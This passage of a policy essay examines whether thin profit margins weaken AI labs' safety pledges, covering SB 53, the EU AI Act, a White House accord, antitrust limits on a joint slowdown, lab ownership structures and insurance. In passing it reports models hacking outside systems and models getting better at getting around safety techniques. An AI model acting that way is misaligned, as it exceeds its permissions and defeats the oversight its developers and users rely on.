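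| Garment codes before 2013 | Thin at the factories | Private auditors | Possible loss of orders | Auditors did not assess the building that collapsed |
| Bangladesh Accord | Thin, with falling prices | Independent engineers | Loss of orders, or arbitration for brands | Factories fixed most hazards |

The schemes that worked had inspectors who knew what to look for and did not depend on the company they inspected. They also had someone outside the company who could impose a serious penalty. The inspectors can come from the industry itself if a regulator backs them, as with INPO in nuclear power. But New York's vehicle testing shows that even government auditors may achieve little when cheating is easy and customers want it.

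Low margins most plausibly undermined self-regulation in garments, where they made repairs hard to afford. They also contributed to the closure of nuclear plants, but not to any visible decline in safety. Weak checking explains the failings of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program better than low margins do. In vehicle testing, weak checking combined with competition for profitable customers. Self-regulation also failed in finance, where profits were high. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after the banks had badly misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices.

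Companies are also more willing to police one another when they expect to suffer for a competitor's mistake. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear companies had this incentive because other power plants could replace theirs, while banks lacked it because the economy can't do without finance. AI labs may be losing this incentive as businesses and governments come to depend on AI. The greater that dependence, the less likely one lab's disaster is to shut down the others, and the less reason they have to insist that their rivals keep their promises.

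## Laws, agreements and ownership rules that hold companies to pledges

Frontier labs now have some legal duties to follow their own safety frameworks, but as of December 2026 no law or agreement limits how fast they develop AI. European law carries the largest penalties. In California, the maximum fine for breaking a framework is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A joint promise to slow down would do the most to reduce the pressure from rivals, but it might be illegal.

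The table lists the main devices that could keep a pledge alive when profits are low, and what each one changes.

| Device | What it mainly changes | Strength today |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Willingness, through fines and a higher chance of detection | Binding, with very small fines |
| EU AI Act | Willingness, and part of a careless rival's advantage | Binding, with large fines but little record of enforcement |
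| White House Accord | Willingness, by helping boards to find breaches | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| Shared safety testing and research | Ability, by spreading the cost | Often lawful, but limited so far |
| Agreement to slow down | The rival's advantage | None in force, and legally risky |
| Public benefit status and special shares | Pressure from investors | In force at Anthropic and OpenAI |
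| Insurance | Willingness, through the price of cover | No requirement to insure against AI catastrophes |

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

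A fine of that size would rarely change a lab's decision about a release, since a month's delay could cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion in revenue. The rules on incidents and whistleblowers may matter more, because they make customers and investors more likely to learn of a broken promise.

SB 53 also leaves each lab to decide what its framework promises. A lab that makes an important change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, and it did not prevent the withdrawal. Because a lab must follow the framework it writes, it also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic can still make bolder promises in its separate voluntary policy, but the duty to follow a framework doesn't clearly cover those promises.

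The EU AI Act imposes duties on AI companies regardless of what they have promised. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Felstead (2025) observes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such rules raise minimum safety standards in a coordinated way. The Act's duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so a lab can't lawfully win European customers by skipping the tests its rivals pay for.

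Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company must write a framework and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is much closer to a duty to pause than anything in SB 53, although each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is optional, and while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

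Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. OpenAI's limit, based on its 2025 revenue, would be about $390 million. Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would allow a fine of about $1 billion in 2027. That is less than the revenue Anthropic might lose by delaying a model for a month. But the Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost much more.

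A fine based on revenue doesn't shrink when margins do, whereas the profit lost with each customer does. Suppose two labs each have $50 billion in yearly revenue, one with a 20 percent operating margin and the other with 4 percent. The maximum fine for either would be $1.5 billion, which is 15 percent of the first lab's profit and 75 percent of the second's. Thin margins would therefore make the fine a stronger deterrent, provided the lab expects the Commission to discover the breach and act on it.

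Congress had passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the federal government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied mainly on self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

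- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board hears from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies had already adopted several of these practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The board committee could still be useful when managers ignore their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives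 would find it harder to dismiss such warnings if safety staff and auditors reported directly to independent directors.

But nobody can enforce the accord. It sets no penalties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Gan points out that companies don't have to publish the audit results. Customers may therefore never learn that a company failed, so the threat of losing them gives the company little reason to comply. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, published its inspection results and let unions take brands to arbitration.

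Audits are cheap compared with computing, so low profit is unlikely to make a lab abandon the accord, but signing it is also weak evidence that a lab would keep an expensive promise. The accord has no terms on speed, and Gan notes that each lab could still develop as fast as it liked if the accord's four layers became law. It also does not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral, whose cheap open-weight models put pressure on the signatories' prices. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

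A federal agency may be able to enforce some promises without a new law. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) describes a broad investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC polices deceptive business conduct and has long brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy policies. It could try the same approach with labs that break their safety frameworks. That would give labs a reason to keep precise promises, but also to make vaguer ones.

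### Why a joint slowdown is legally risky

A lab that fears losing customers to a faster rival would find it much easier to slow down if the rival agreed to do the same. In the United States, however, such an agreement could violate the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn the most harmful kinds, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

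Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a court could easily see a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the main things antitrust law exists to prevent. A lab that pauses alone avoids this problem because it has made no agreement, but pausing alone also costs a lab the most.

One of OpenAI's oldest promises, made in its charter, is to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks OpenAI could probably stop competing lawfully if it made that decision alone. But it would need the other project's consent to assist it, and doing both might amount to an illegal agreement between competitors. The condition is also so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

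On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that labs slow down together and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days after the proposal, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. They argue that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

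The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but they accuse the companies of wanting to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite, as evidence of coordination, a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the employees were asking governments to support a global slowdown, and people may ask for a law without agreeing to restrict anything themselves. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

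Plaintiffs may struggle to prove that executives who praised the same essay had made an agreement. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs who win can generally recover three times their losses. If a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million.

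### The case against an exemption

The Trump administration criticized the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulation, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the request "moat-digging" and that the companies had asked for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks in the meantime.

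Thin margins make it more reasonable to suspect that labs would agree to a joint pause to protect their profits. A lab in a price war would benefit commercially from a pause because it could keep selling its current model without having to match a rival's next one. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether the labs had agreed to slow down for that reason or for safety.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an argument very close to the claim that thin margins weaken safety. The society had banned its members from competing on price, saying that low fees would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense and said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Labs therefore can't expect a court to excuse an agreement just because it would relieve competitive pressure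 on safety.

Antitrust law still lets AI companies do a lot together on safety. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. One suggested a standard-setting organization. Another warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. A third thought the best policy was for governments to regulate frontier AI directly, because the major developers had shown that their incentives would not make them safe. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

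Labs could test one another's models, report accidents to one another or share computing power for safety work. Sharing computing power could help a lab with little money by spreading the cost of tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would probably protect shared testing but not a joint pause. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, with outside review. A quicker option is for labs to describe a plan to the Justice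 Department and ask whether it would object.

There is some hope for clearer rules, since Felstead notes that Ferguson voted in December 2024 against withdrawing the government's guidelines on cooperation between competitors. But guidance alone would not hold labs to an agreement, because any of them could still leave it. A law that limited every lab would avoid both the uncertainty about what cooperation is allowed and the risk of labs leaving.

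### Anthropic's trust and founder share

Ownership rules can protect managers from investors who want faster growth, but they don't give a lab more money or slow its rivals. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests, the interests of people it affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

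This status lets directors put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to do so in any particular case. Delaware law generally protects directors' decisions about how to balance the two if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and did not act irrationally. Under that law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty to balance them, so the victims of an AI disaster could not use it to challenge a broken pledge.

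Anthropic divides control among several groups:

| Group | Main power | Share of the profits from this power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| Founders' company | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| Employees, excluding founders | Votes on a few special matters | None |
| Ordinary shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |

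The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The seven founders hold their votes through a single special share, and even an investor who bought every other share could not outvote them on general matters. This strongly protects the founders' judgment from impatient shareholders, which matters more now that the company is listed. But it does not protect any particular pledge, and shareholders who wanted the company to pause could not force the founders to do so.

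Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Both groups own ordinary shares, so a long pause could cost them a lot of money. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust existed when Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, so it did not guarantee that the pledge would last.

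The prospectus also limits the pressure investors can apply, since shareholders can't easily complain about a cost the company warned them to expect. Nolan reports that Anthropic devotes about 94 pages to risks and warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that this may make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended.

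Mowshowitz thinks the document nonetheless understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors may have bought shares without expecting a long delay and would have more reason to object to one.

### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owned only about 26 percent of the business at the time, but it appoints the directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

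On paper, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance different interests, and state officials have a role in enforcing it. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and they have to decide what counts as a safety question and whether a delay would serve the mission.

OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be to use formal power against people with money at stake. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal right to fire him, but it could not run the company without employees and funding. The dispute was not about a specific safety pledge, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if directors ordered an expensive pause.

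A lab that needs cash is especially exposed to this pressure, because new investors can refuse to invest or demand better terms. Investors haven't tested Anthropic's structure in this way since the company built up its enormous reserves. OpenAI is closer to such a test. In September 2026 Altman said that it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", even though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu). Staying private spares OpenAI from quarterly profit forecasts but doesn't reduce the amount it has to raise.

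### Could insurers reward safety?

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has its own reasons to check whether a lab is careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by a researcher at an AI insurance company, explains that insurance can make a lab more or less safe. An insured lab may take more risks because someone else will pay for the damage. But the insurer can inspect the lab, charge less for good safeguards, make the lab pay part of any loss, or refuse coverage. Insurance makes the lab safer only if these measures reduce risk more than being insured increases it.

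Suppose the law required a lab to buy $100 billion of insurance against a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by $500 million, so the lab would save money by installing it for $300 million. This saving would not depend on the lab's profit margin or on whether its customers cared about safety.

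The insurance requirement would matter most for a lab with few assets, which otherwise has little reason to pay for safeguards against damage it could never afford to cover. But the lab would also have to pay a premium of $1 billion a year, which would leave a company with thin margins less money for everything else.

Insurers can offer such a discount only if they can measure the risk, and AI catastrophes are unusually hard to measure. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often they happen. The models change every few months, and Anthropic warns that it may become less able to tell how they will behave. Companies around the world use the same few models, so one flaw could cause a huge number of claims at once. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. If a disaster caused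 $1 trillion of damage, $100 billion of cover would give the lab only a tenth of the incentive it should have.

Competition could weaken insurers' standards too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites critics who have found insurers charging too little to win customers, or encouraging customers to complete checklists instead of reducing risk. An insurer competing on price might be no stricter about safety than the labs it covers.

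The paper therefore recommends a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only. A single specialized insurer would cover them, ideally a mutual, which its customers own together. Each lab would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to insist that they take care, as nuclear companies do through shared inspections. A lab could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because it would then be insuring itself.

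An insurance requirement would add a similar kind of cost for every lab it covered, so a careless lab could not get ahead by going uninsured. The labs could still race, and foreign or open-weight developers outside the scheme would still have the advantage of avoiding that cost. But if a lab needed insurance to operate, the insurer could stop it by refusing cover, a power that almost no outsider has today.
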